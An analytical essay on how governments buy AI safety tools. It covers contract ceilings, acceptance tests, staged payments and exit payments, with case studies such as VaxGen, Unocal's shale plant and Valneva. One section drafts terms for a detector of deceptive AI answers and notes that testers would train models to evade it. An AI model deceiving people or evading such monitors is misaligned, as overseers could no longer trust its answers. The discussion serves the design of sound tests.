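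In a hypothetical contract, an agency hires a company to monitor its AI systems for one year at $5 million, with four one-year options at the same price. The potential value is $25 million, but the agency obligates only $5 million at the start. If it exercises two of the options and then stops, the company will have earned $15 million. The agency will have met its commitments, but anyone who valued the company on $25 million of revenue will have overestimated that revenue by $10 million.

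The eight cents does not measure a supplier's chance of being paid. Many of these contracts are recent, and agencies normally obligate money year by year, so the obligated share would start low and rise even if every project went to plan. A better measure would compare the final payments on a group of completed contracts with their original ceilings. The Brookings figures are also a snapshot of a market that was growing extremely fast, and they cover all kinds of AI, of which safety work is presumably a small part.

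Still, if agencies had ordered the same share of the ceiling on the Pentagon's testing agreement, its 79 vendors would have received about $19.5 million in total, or roughly $250,000 each. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but a company that spent millions developing a testing tool because of the ceiling would have taken a large risk.

Brookings also found that many vendors had only one or two contracts, and concluded that the federal government was still experimenting with AI. A small supplier may expect its first contract to lead to a long relationship, even though the agency considers it one of several trials and expects to drop most of them.

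### Testing agreements that involve no purchase

Suppliers could also misread the agreements that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has signed with AI developers. In May 2026 the centre reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do related research with the companies.

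The developers provide access to their models and the government does the testing. Axios reported no payment to the developers and no order for outside evaluators or their tools. The agreements may eventually create such orders, since the centre will have more models to test and may need help. They could equally reduce demand for private evaluators, because a developer whose model the government has already evaluated has less reason to pay for another evaluation. A company that sells evaluations should therefore leave the agreements out of its revenue forecast.

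### The purchases side by side

The table lists the terms of each purchase. "Not stated" means the official notice or announcement does not include the figure, and "unconfirmed" means the figure may be public but is uncertain.

| Purchase | Announced sum | Ceiling | Guaranteed minimum | Amount spent | Length | Right to follow-on orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI scheme as a whole | Up to £180m | £10m per contract | None for applicants | £5.1m awarded; payments not stated | 12–24 months per contract proposed in April | None announced |
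| Sovereign AI, Arondite | £3.1m | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None announced |
| Sovereign AI, Doubleword | £2m | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 18 months | None announced |
| AI Security Institute's predecessor, Trail of Bits | £406,100 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About two months, judging by the title | No options |
| AI Security Institute, Rethink Priorities UK | £5m (first estimate £2.5m) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No options |
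| AI Security Institute, RAND Europe | £348,959 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Six months | Not stated |
| European AI Office, six lots | €9.08m | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Pentagon testing agreement, 79 vendors | $249m | $249m, shared | None | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None; agencies choose whether to order |

No row of the table contains a guaranteed minimum above zero, though this is the figure a supplier most needs. Its absence matters less than it may seem for the British research contracts, because the department has ordered defined work and will normally owe the price once the supplier completes it. Under the Pentagon's agreement, however, a vendor could stay on the list for years and earn nothing.

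### Research and pilots, with no promise to buy at scale

None of these purchases is an advance commitment to buy a finished safety tool at scale. The British contracts pay for research, evaluations and demonstrators, and the European tender pays for expert help and for tools that the winning bidders will mostly build during the contract. The Pentagon's agreement could lead to large purchases of finished tools, but a framework with a spending ceiling is one of the weakest kinds of commitment. Intelligence agencies may have made stronger commitments in secret, but secret commitments do little to attract new suppliers.

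One objection is that it is too early to promise to buy finished tools. AI agents are changing so fast that a government that ordered 10,000 licences for a monitoring product in 2026 might well find it obsolete by 2028. A pilot costs a few million pounds, and officials learn from it what they need. This objection seems right for agent security, because the public brief leaves the form of the solution open and the government would have struggled to write an acceptance test for it.

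The objection is weaker for hardware, where the supplier has to spend heavily before it can sell anything. The device firm from the earlier examples needs £12 million for development and makes £3,000 on each device it sells, so it has to sell 4,000 to break even. Suppose Sovereign AI ran a competition for verification devices and gave the firm a typical contract of £3 million towards development. The firm would have £9 million left to recover and would need to sell 3,000. With the largest possible contract, £10 million, it would need to sell only about 670.

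A research contract can therefore reduce the purchase guarantee a supplier needs. Guaranteeing 4,000 devices at £5,000 each would commit the government to £20 million, while a £10 million research contract followed by a guarantee of 670 devices would commit it to about £13.4 million. With the research contract, the government would get far fewer devices for its money and would lose the £10 million if the technology failed, but the firm could afford to start work under either arrangement. With the research contract alone, the firm would be £2 million short and have no assured customer.

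Sovereign AI could add such a guarantee to a future competition by naming a department that must buy a modest quantity if the demonstrator passes an agreed test. This would be easiest in health and defence, where the partner department is also the likely customer. For agent security, the partner is the National Cyber Security Centre, which mainly gives advice, and the organisations that need the tool are spread across the economy. The government would have to decide which department would pay before it could promise to buy anything.

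## Deciding whether a tool meets the terms

A government may promise to buy 6,000 devices if they pass an agreed test. If officials can decide afterwards what counts as passing, they can get out of the purchase by rejecting the devices. Under American rules, a supplier that does not deliver what it promised is in default. On a fixed-price contract, the agency then owes nothing for unfinished work and can charge the supplier the extra cost of buying elsewhere. The supplier gets the more generous settlement for termination for convenience only if a court or appeals board later finds that it was not in default.

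Even a test that is run honestly can fail a good product by chance. Suppose the device firm's product must catch at least 95 of 100 attempts to disguise a large training run as something harmless, and its long-run catch rate is exactly 95%. It will pass only about 62% of the time. The firm spends £12 million on development and earns an £18 million margin if the product passes, so it needs a 67% chance of passing to break even on average. A device that catches 97% of attempts would pass about 92% of the time, so the firm has to build a device with a catch rate above the 95% set in the terms.

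Lowering the pass mark to 90 would help the firm, but a device that catches only 90% of attempts would then pass more than half the time. A longer test works better: with 400 attempts and a pass mark of 372, the 95% device passes about 97% of the time and the 90% device about 2%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, since testers who repeat one trick 400 times learn little more than they would from trying it once.

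### Thresholds, judges and changes to the terms

A numerical threshold lets a supplier run the test before delivery and show investors the result, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. Expert judgement can catch a useless product that satisfies the wording, but a supplier can't predict that judgement years ahead. The published brief for Sovereign AI's agent security competition sets no numerical threshold, which is reasonable for a research contract but would be a poor basis for a promise to buy thousands of licences.

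Who judges the tool matters as much as how the terms are worded. A buyer that no longer wants a tool has a reason to fail it, and a laboratory that relies on suppliers for income has a reason to pass it. Gavi's manufacturers were judged by an independent committee and the World Health Organization's approval process, but AI safety has no equivalent of either. In Britain the obvious technical judge is the AI Security Institute. But under the changes set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute is in the same department that leads the civil service's adoption of AI, so one department could be both customer and judge. The institute also builds evaluations, which a supplier might regard as competition.

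For hardware, Britain has the Scaling Inference Lab, which the government's research agency ARIA set up to test new computing systems on real workloads. ARIA (2026) put in £50 million, and the government has promised at least £20 million more. The lab should have the right equipment, but its job includes helping companies to win customers, which could make it hard to judge their products impartially. Independent experts will be hard to find anywhere in so small a field, because most of them probably know one another. A workable compromise is that each side chooses one expert and those two choose a third, with a deadline for the decision so that the buyer can't delay payment by delaying the test.

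A buyer that can change the terms can also take back part of the price. Suppose the firm has spent £8 million of its £12 million development budget when a new generation of AI chips appears. The government asks for a device that fits them, which adds £7 million to the development cost. The firm still has £11 million to spend and an £18 million margin to gain, so it carries on, although the project as a whole now loses £1 million. The government could add almost £14 million of extra work before the firm would do better to stop. The request might be sensible, since the device has to fit the chips it is used with, but it affects the supplier in the same way as hold-up over the price.

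### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The British government's best-known advance purchase commitment for AI hardware is for inference chips, which run AI models after they have been trained. These chips are not safety tools, and a chip could meet every performance target without making any model safer. The commitment is still a useful example of how a government writes one for AI equipment.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the original terms in a November 2025 letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*. The government would act as "first customer" and spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark. The promise was subject to due diligence because, according to Wired-Gov's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”*, the government had not tried such a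 commitment before.

Press coverage made the UK government's commitment sound firmer than it was. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, reported that the science secretary, Liz Kendall, would offer "guaranteed payments" to British start-ups, on the model of COVID-19 vaccine purchases. Lumai, an Oxford company that makes processors that compute with light and a possible supplier, welcomed the commitment in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) as "a significant signal of intent", which was more accurate.

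In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The money became part of a £750 million budget for a supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines that researchers and small companies can use for free. Another £250 million would pay for more specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million would go on hardware from established vendors, the data centre and its infrastructure.

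| | November 2025 | June 2026 | Late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Up to £100m | £150m | £150m |
| Eligible suppliers | UK start-ups | Makers of next-generation hardware, with no stated nationality rule | No further rule stated |
| Test | A "high-performance" benchmark | Better than the current state of the art | "Novel, high-performance" inference hardware |
| Timetable | Not stated | Award in summer 2026, full system in 2030 | Award in summer 2026, first chips running in early 2028 |
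| Main condition | Due diligence | Pre-agreed technical specifications | Host site still to be chosen |

The government changed the eligibility rule without breaking a contract, because it had not signed one. Parallel Parliament (2025) recorded a promise in the House of Commons to UK start-ups that "struggle to get off the ground without investment". Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* pointed out that, by June, the plan did not require the government to buy from UK-based companies. A British start-up that had begun work in November in the hope of a protected market might have faced foreign competitors seven months later.

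The government also described the test loosely. In the notes to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the press release for the plan, it defined advance market commitments as binding and said they were based on technical specifications agreed beforehand. Successful hardware would have to outperform the state of the art. The government gave no figure in any of these announcements and did not say whether performance meant speed, energy use or the cost of each answer, although bidders may have seen more detailed tender documents.

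Whether a chip meets the terms could depend on when it is compared with its rivals. If the best chips doubled in performance every two years, a chip that was 50% better than its rivals in August 2026 would be about 11% worse than the newest ones by February 2028. A supplier would want the contract to name the rival chip, the workload and the date of the comparison, because it can't design a chip to beat an unknown rival. The government would object because it might then have to buy chips that were no longer the best.

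The supplier also depends on the building that will house the supercomputer, and in July 2026 the department in charge was still asking who might host it. The first phase needs up to 10 megawatts of power. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) asked possible hosts how they would help to install and test the new chips. If payment depends on a test in the finished machine and the site is late, a company could have working chips but be unable to prove that they work. A right to run the test elsewhere, perhaps at the Scaling Inference Lab, would remove that risk cheaply.

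Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that same month and abolished DSIT in his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Its work went mainly to the Cabinet Office and a new business department. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called this a big mistake. Industry estimates suggested the reorganisation could take six months, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

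The commitment survived on paper after Burnham took office. DSIT's updated notice of 29 July still included the £150 million and an award that summer. But the government does not appear to have announced an award by early December 2026. It may have signed a contract privately, or the contract may be late. Until a supplier has a signed contract, the promise is only a statement of intent with a budget.

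The government now owns shares in two possible suppliers. It invested in OLIX in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, and in Fractile in November. Neither company has to bid, and the investments may have nothing to do with the commitment. But if either does bid, passing the test would raise the value of the government's shares, and a losing rival would have good reason to ask who ran the test. An outside judge would also protect the company the government has invested in, because officials anxious to look fair might otherwise be too strict with it.

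The promise may also not matter much to Fractile, given its finances. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* put Fractile's November funding round at over £500 million and the company's value at over £5 billion. A company that can raise that much does not need £150 million of public orders to get started, though a first customer may still help it sell to others. A smaller chip company with no other backers would depend far more on passing the test.

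### VaxGen and payment on delivery

In November 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services signed a contract to pay VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose. This was the first big purchase under Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion programme that Congress created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, and the department would pay only on delivery.

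The department had money set aside and a strong reason to buy, so the promise was good on the measures that matter most elsewhere. But the vaccine was at an early stage. Although the government had paid for some of its development under separate contracts, VaxGen still had to solve serious manufacturing problems, finish clinical trials and expand production, largely with investors' money, before it could earn anything from the purchase contract.

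In May 2006 the department agreed to later delivery dates, which kept the contract in force but delayed VaxGen's first payment. In November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, blocked the next clinical trial because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable in storage. The contract required VaxGen to start that trial by 18 December. It missed the date, and the department ended the contract for default the next day.

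The government's case was reasonable. It was buying the vaccine for an emergency stockpile, where doses might sit for years, so a vaccine that lost its strength was of little use. It had already given VaxGen more time, and each further delay meant the country would rely on an older vaccine for longer. VaxGen thought it could fix the problem, but the government had no assurance of that and could spend the money it had set aside on something else.

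The government also contributed to the company's difficulties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the contract in 2007. It found that the department had bought the vaccine too early and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks, with too little technical expertise and few ways to raise more money. It also found that nobody had settled at the start what data the vaccine would need for emergency use. The FDA issued its general guidance on this only in 2005, after VaxGen had signed, and the department's own plans for the vaccine changed over time. The auditors concluded that this had caused confusion about what VaxGen had to do for the department to accept its vaccine.

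VaxGen cut about half its workforce and in 2008 sold the vaccine to Emergent BioSolutions, which made the older vaccine, for $2 million and possibly up to $8 million more. A large drug company might have absorbed the delay and tried again. Earlier payments would have let VaxGen hire more experts and survive longer, but they might not have made the vaccine stable, and the government might have lost much more money.

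On the day the contract ended, President Bush signed a law that changed the payment rules. The old law had let the department advance up to 10% of a contract's value, which a supplier had to repay if it failed. The new law also allowed payments of 5% for each milestone, up to a total of half the contract's value. The supplier could keep each payment once it had reached the milestone. On a contract of VaxGen's size, each milestone payment would have been worth almost $44 million.

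### Draft terms for two safety tools

VaxGen's buyer could measure whether a vaccine had lost its strength, but some AI safety tools are much harder to check. The table gives hypothetical terms for the verification device and for a tool whose developer claims it can detect deception in AI models.

| | Chip verification device | Deception detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it must do | Catch at least 372 of 400 disguised training runs | Flag at least 90% of deceptive answers from 20 models the supplier has never seen |
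| Limit on side effects | Slow the chip by no more than 2% | Flag no more than 1% of honest answers |
| Resistance to attack | A team with 90 days and £1 million cannot forge a record | Testers train some of the models to evade the detector |
| Scope | One named generation of chip | Named types of model, with a month to adapt to each new one |
| Judge | A laboratory that both sides choose | Three experts, who decide which answers were deceptive before they see the detector's results |

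The supplier could cheat by tuning the device to the test workloads. The device sits in the chip's data path, so it will probably slow the chip most when traffic is heavy, and a supplier would naturally suggest workloads with light traffic. A buyer who wanted to escape the commitment could choose a workload with heavy traffic that no data centre runs. Both sides could agree on a long list of realistic workloads in the contract and let the laboratory draw the test from it at random after delivery.

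The attack test is harder to settle. A pass means only that one team failed to break the device in 90 days, and someone cleverer may succeed a year later. Under the standard American inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, the government's acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. The two sides could then argue for years over whether a weakness was a hidden defect or the attacker had invented a new technique. A better contract would make the supplier repair mistakes in how it built the device and make the government pay for defences against attacks that nobody knew of at the time.

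The device will also go out of date when chip makers change their designs. It may still be useful for years afterwards, because data centres keep older chips running and a government may want to check them. The terms should tie the purchase to a number of existing chips, so that the government doesn't have to buy devices for chips nobody installed.

A deeper problem with testing the detector is that testers must know when a model is being deceptive. Some detectors read a model's internal states while it answers and learn to separate honest examples from dishonest ones. Testers can train models to deceive so that they know the right answers, but the detector may then learn to recognise only the traces of that training. It would score very well on the test and be useless on a model that had learned to deceive by itself. Testers can reduce this risk by giving honest models similar training,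 but they still cannot be sure that models trained to deceive resemble those that learn to do so by themselves.

A tool can also reach the pass marks without being useful. Suppose a detector flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, as the terms require, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, it will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. That might be workable if a second tool checks the alarms, but not if a person has to. The buyer could then fairly complain that it had paid for a tool it couldn't use, even though the supplier had met the terms.

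The two sides could also dispute what counts as deception. A model may state something false because it is mistaken, because a user asked it to play a villain, or because it is telling the user what they want to hear. Asking the experts to decide which answers are deceptive before they see the tool's results stops them from favouring either side, but they may still disagree. The terms could exclude answers the experts disagree on, but these would include some of the cases the government most needs help with.

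New models would also make the detector obsolete sooner than the verification device. The supplier may have to adapt the detector to every model, and it could stop working altogether if a developer changes its designs or restricts access to internal states. A government could reasonably sign a binding contract for thousands of verification devices on terms like these. For the detector, research contracts and a paid test on each important new model would suit both sides better, because no one yet knows how to write a test good enough to justify a commitment of several years.

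### Paying in stages and revising the test

Staged payments reduce what a supplier loses if it fails the final test. Suppose the device firm's development has four stages of £3 million each, and the government pays £1.5 million at the end of each stage. Each payment is 5% of a £30 million contract, the share American law now allows. The government then pays £4,000 for each device instead of £5,000, so it still spends £30 million in all. The firm never has more than £7.5 million of its own money at risk during development, compared with £12 million without staged payments. If it finishes all four stages but fails the final test, it loses £6 million. To break even on average, it needs a 50% chance of passing, down from 67%.

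If the device failed, the government would still have spent £6 million. The lower break-even point would also attract some weaker firms, because projects that are unlikely to succeed would become worth trying. The payments should therefore depend on results that someone outside the firm can check, such as a prototype that records a training run correctly. Paying for a finished design document would mostly reward firms for writing it, even if they had made little progress towards a working device.

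Milestones can also hurt the supplier. VaxGen lost its contract over a milestone that carried no payment under the purchase contract and came long before the company was due to deliver. Each milestone gives the buyer another date on which it could end the contract, so a small firm should ask for time to fix a missed milestone and for the right to keep what it has earned for earlier ones. It might also ask for more time whenever a regulator or the buyer causes the delay.

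The terms will still have to change if the threat does. A contract can list the events that permit a change, such as a new generation of chips or a successful attack, and let the judge decide whether one has happened. If the buyer wants a change, it should pay for the extra work and move the deadline. In the example of the new chips, the government would have to pay the firm another £7 million to restore its £6 million profit. The government would then ask for the change only if it thought the change was worth that much.

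A supplier knows more about that work than anyone else and could exaggerate its cost, so the judge should also approve the estimate. If the government thinks the price is too high, it could keep the original test and buy the original device, or end the contract and pay for the stages the supplier has completed. If the contract also included an exit payment, officials would have less reason to claim that a working device had failed.

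## When a cheaper or better alternative appears

A tool can pass every test in its contract and still lose its customer to a cheaper or better alternative. The supplier's compensation then depends on what the buyer signed. A buyer that cancels a signed order usually owes the supplier something for the promised sales. A buyer that lets a contract expire owes nothing for the renewals the supplier hoped for, and one that never promised anything is free to buy from another supplier.

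Buyers who have made no commitment readily leave their suppliers, as American mask makers have twice discovered. Signed commitments have held up better. The US government paid an oil company about twice the market price for years after Congress had turned against the programme. But the British government's signed order with Valneva, a French vaccine company, lasted only a year.

### Mask makers without contracts

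American factories made 90% of the surgical masks worn in the United States until 2004, when all the major sellers switched to imports, according to Bowen (2020), in *Congressional Subcommittee Testimony*. Bowen is an executive at Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company that makes masks domestically. When swine flu caused a shortage in 2009, the company bought a factory, built more machines and grew from 80 employees to 250. Bowen asked his new customers to stay, and "everybody said they would, but they didn't", he recalled in WHYY's *U.S. companies shifted to make N95 respirators during COVID. Now, they’re struggling*. Chinese manufacturers soon held 90% of the American market, as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Why American mask makers are going out of business* reported, and Prestige Ameritech had to lay people off.

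Many of these customers were hospitals, so the episode is better evidence about spoken assurances than about governments. But it later affected the government too. In January 2020 Bowen had four idle production lines that could make 7 million N95 respirators a month. According to The Nation Thailand's *Ousted vaccine official testifies U.S. lacks master plan for medical equipment*, he offered to restart them, probably within 90 days, if the government signed a long-term contract that would let him hire about 100 people. The health department told him it would buy masks through its procurement process, KVIA reported, and Bowen told Congress that he would not hire workers he might soon have to fire. If the lines had been running from May, they could have made 56 million respirators by the end of the year.

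Companies that expanded or started up in 2020 had the same experience. By June 2021, Premium-PPE, in Virginia, was making nearly 90% fewer masks a month than at its peak, and its staff had fallen from as many as 280 to about 50. The company blamed Chinese masks priced at less than a cent each (Hoyama, 2021, *China's 1-cent masks drive US manufacturers to the brink*). American producers accused their Chinese rivals of selling below cost, although CNN, in a story carried by KRDO, had not verified the one-cent price. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because people buy fewer masks as a pandemic eases.

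The founder of a trade association for small mask makers expected 28 members to close within 60 to 90 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Many companies that made N95 masks during height of pandemic*. He was too pessimistic, as the association was still asking for long-term federal contracts in April 2022, though its membership had shrunk as companies failed (Advisory Board, 2022).

Each hospital saved money by switching, and those that had signed no contract were free to do so. But the price of an imported mask doesn't reflect the value of having a domestic factory in the next shortage, and the association's founder warned that failing companies would send their machines to the dump. Congress tried to preserve some demand for domestic products with the Make PPE in America Act of 2021, which requires certain agencies to buy American protective equipment on contracts of at least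 two years. An industry group later complained in Textile World that the Department of Veterans Affairs had not complied. In January 2026, Medicare's administrators were still inviting comments on how hospitals might buy American, and received one from Coalition for a Prosperous America (2026), a group that represents domestic producers. Teams that evaluate AI models could similarly disappear if their customers all moved to a cheaper automated service, and training replacements would take years.

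### Synthetic fuels after the oil price fell

The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation is a harder test of government promises because ordinary oil became much cheaper while its contracts were running. Congress created the corporation in 1980 to help companies produce fuel from sources such as coal and oil shale. Congress made $16.5 billion available, cut this to $7.9 billion by 1985, and that December withdrew all uncommitted money and voted to close the corporation. By then the corporation had committed only $1.7 billion, to four projects, according to *Alternative Fuels* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

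The law that closed the corporation barred new awards but preserved all rights under awards that were already legally binding (GPO, 2016). The Treasury took over the contracts. The largest was for a shale oil plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado, owned by a subsidiary of the oil company Unocal. Under a 1981 agreement, the government had guaranteed Unocal $42.50 a barrel, adjusted for inflation, and would pay the difference whenever the market price was lower, up to $400 million in all. Unocal had expected to make a profit without needing the guaranteed price, which was slightly below the 1980 market price.

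In April 1987, a year after Congress's closing date for the corporation, the Treasury made its first payment. The guaranteed price had risen to $44.93 a barrel and the market price was $11.13, so for 12,570 barrels it paid:

12,570 × ($44.93 − $11.13) = about $425,000

By 1991 the government had paid Unocal $114 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal to Close Sole U.S. Commercial Oil Shale Plant* (1991). This was well below the $400 million ceiling because the plant never worked properly. Even in 1990, its best year, it produced only 1.5 million barrels, less than half its design capacity. The guaranteed price averaged $49.77 that year and Unocal put the oil's market value at $24.17, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Unocal to Close the Nation’s Last Shale Oil Project*. The subsidy was therefore about $38 million, when full production would have earned $84 million. The guarantee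 protected Unocal from cheap oil, but because of the plant's technical problems the company still lost $7 million in 1990 and suspended production the following June.

Dow Chemical also had a price guarantie, worth up to $620 million over ten years from 1987, according to EPRI. The *Dow syngas project environmental monitoring review committee meeting report* records that Treasury officials attended a review of Dow's plant in September 1994. This suggests the government was still honouring the contract, although their attendance doesn't prove that it was paying.

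Commitments that were not yet final were much less durable. In December 1983 the corporation signed a letter of intent to give Unocal up to $2.7 billion in further price guarantees for two larger plants. Five of the corporation's seven directors then resigned, leaving too few to approve an award. Meanwhile, Congress cut the budget and the first plant kept breaking down. The two sides dropped the plan in August 1985.

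The Great Plains project, which turned coal into gas, lost its guarantee even though it met its production targets. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had approved up to $720 million, on condition that the sponsors' payments on a government-backed loan were restructured. The Energy Department rejected the deal because oil and gas prices were too low to make the project economical, and the sponsors defaulted on the $1.54 billion loan, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985). A supplier should not rely on a promise that needs a second department's approval until that department has approved it.

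Honouring Unocal's guarantee was good for the government's reputation but expensive for the country. The plant took in about $75 million from sales and subsidies in 1990 and still lost money, so it must have cost more than that to run, while the oil it produced was worth about $36 million. The government was also paying to learn whether the technology worked, which might have justified the first year or two. But it paid only for oil, so Unocal had to keep producing to collect anything. Both sides might have been better off if the contract had let the government pay Unocal a lump sum to stop producing.

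### Britain's order from Valneva

In September 2020 the British government ordered 60 million doses of Valneva's COVID-19 vaccine for 2021, took options on another 130 million, and invested in a factory in Livingston, Scotland, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *UK rips up COVID-19 vaccine contract with Valneva* (2021). Vienna BioCenter's *Valneva announces UK Government exercise of option for 40 million doses* reported that the government soon exercised an option on 40 million doses for 2022, leaving options on 90 million. Mellor (2021) put the deal's value at up to €1.4 billion. If that figure covers all 190 million doses at one price, the 100 million on firm order were worth about €740 million.

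The government ended the contract in September 2021, saying that Valneva had breached its obligations. Valneva denied this, and its shares fell by 45%. Neither side published details of the alleged breach, but delay may have been part of it, since deliveries planned for 2021 were now due to start in 2022. Sajid Javid, the health secretary, cited commercial reasons in the House of Commons and said that the vaccine would not win approval. He later corrected the statement about approval, and the British regulator approved the vaccine in April 2022.

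Britain had by then vaccinated most adults with other companies' products, so it plausibly ended the contract because it no longer needed the doses, though the public evidence doesn't settle this. The contract let the government cancel anyway, and Valneva (2022) said it had accepted the termination on that basis, effective 10 October 2021. A buyer that has both a right to cancel and a complaint about performance has little reason to say which mattered more.

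The two sides settled in June 2022, nine months after the notice. Valneva had owed the government royalties on vaccine made at the Livingston facilities and sold abroad. Valneva's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) exempted an initial amount of those sales and treated the forgone royalties as if the government had paid them to Valneva in advance. Valneva would pay royalties on some later sales, up to a combined €100 million. Both sides waived their claims, and neither admitted fault.

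The company blacked out the royalty rates and sales thresholds in the published version, so outsiders cannot tell what the settlement was worth. Even if all €100 million had been forgone royalties, it would have been less than a seventh of the rough value of the firm order. Valneva had also received other public money, including for clinical trials. But royalty relief helps a company only if it finds other customers, and Valneva's order from the European Union was in doubt, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Valneva reaches COVID-19 vaccine settlement with UK government* (2022). Because a glut that drives away one buyer will probably drive away the others, an AI safety company should try to agree a cash exit payment before it signs.

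### When a buyer should leave

Switching to a cheaper supplier can benefit society as a whole or just move money from the supplier to the buyer. Suppose the device firm has already spent £12 million on development and can make 6,000 devices for £2,000 each, which the government has promised to buy for £5,000 each. A rival then offers an equally good device at its own production cost of £1,000. The government would save £24 million by switching, but society would save only the £6 million difference in production costs. The other £18 million would come from the first firm's lost margin.

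If the rival's production cost is £3,000 per device, the government still saves £12 million by switching. But society is £6 million worse off, because it spends £18 million making devices that the first firm could have made for £12 million.

An exit payment equal to the £18 million lost margin makes the government bear the firm's loss. The government would still leave for the £1,000 device and be £6 million better off, but it would not pay £18 million to save £12 million. It would leave only for a price below the £2,000 the first firm spends to make each device. A smaller payment, such as a £12 million refund of development costs, lets the government leave in some cases when it should stay.

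| Rival's cost and price | Government saves before any exit payment | Effect on society | With a £12m exit payment | With an £18m exit payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £24m | Gains £6m | Leaves | Leaves |
| £2,500 | £15m | Loses £3m | Leaves | Stays |
| £3,000 | £12m | Loses £6m | Gains nothing by leaving | Stays |

The same reasoning applies to a better product. If the rival's device catches more evasion, and the government values that improvement at £500 per device, the government should treat the rival's price as £500 lower.

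These results depend on the rival selling at cost. A rival that could make devices for £1,000 might well charge £2,500. A government facing an £18 million exit payment would then stay with its original supplier, although switching would save society £6 million. The firms could solve this if the contract let the original supplier buy devices from the rival, at £1,500 say, and deliver those instead.

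Full compensation also encourages the supplier to invest too much. Suppose the firm could spend another £2 million on machinery that cuts its production cost by £500 a device, saving £3 million in all, and there is a 50% chance that the £1,000 rival will make the machinery useless. The expected saving is £1.5 million, so the machinery isn't worth buying. But if the exit payment covers whatever margin the firm loses, the machinery raises that payment from £18 million to £21 million. The firm then gains £3 million whether or not the rival appears, so it buys the machinery.

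Fixing the payment at signing removes this incentive, because the firm then benefits from the machinery only if it makes the devices. The payment could be £3,000 for each device not yet delivered, minus any development money the firm has not yet spent. An American agency would need special authority for this, since its standard terms exclude lost profit. A government should also make the payment only if the firm has developed a device that works, or the firm would have little reason to finish one.

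### How fast AI safety tools lose their value

Software suppliers are the most exposed to cheaper rivals. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for the programme of that name at the research agency ARIA, AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team used to produce in several months. One of her examples is a test called MirrorCode, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost £6,000 to £51,000 at £3,000 a week for one engineer. Copying a program is easier than inventing one, but the company that invented it can still lose sales to a cheaper copy.

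Suppose a company spends £3 million on monitoring software that costs £500,000 a year to run for an agency. It charges the agency £1.5 million a year, so it needs three years to recover its investment. After a year, a rival copies the software for £300,000. The rival could charge £650,000 a year and recover its costs in two years. The agency would save £850,000 a year by declining to renew with the first company, which would be left with £2 million of its investment unrecovered.

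Falling computing costs are less of a problem for evaluators than for software companies. Each test becomes cheaper to run, and a buyer may ask for a lower price, but more capable models also need longer and harder tests. Evaluators also usually invest much less than software companies before their first sale.

Free tools are already common. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Sovereign AI's brief on agent security favours open-source frameworks. ARIA will release its tools for mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. Free code threatens companies that sell only code, but it could benefit those that sell services, because someone still has to install the tools, adapt them and take responsibility for the results.

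AI developers can also include monitoring with their models at no extra charge. This would satisfy many businesses, but it wouldn't give a government an independent check on the developer, and an agency that uses models from several developers may want one tool that covers them all. Investors also seem to see room for outside suppliers, since most of the money that went into AI safety companies in early 2026 was for evaluation, robustness and monitoring. The verification device's most dangerous competitor is probably a chip maker that builds the same function into its next chip, which would leave the device useful only for checking older chips.

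### ARIA's change of plan

AI progress can make a line of research unnecessary, or at least lead its funder to think so. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. As part of the programme, ARIA planned to award £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning needed for these guarantees. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

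In late 2025, shortly before applications for the main award closed, ARIA stopped the selection. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained why in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default". He had already told colleagues they would probably choose none of the applicants. The technology chief suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

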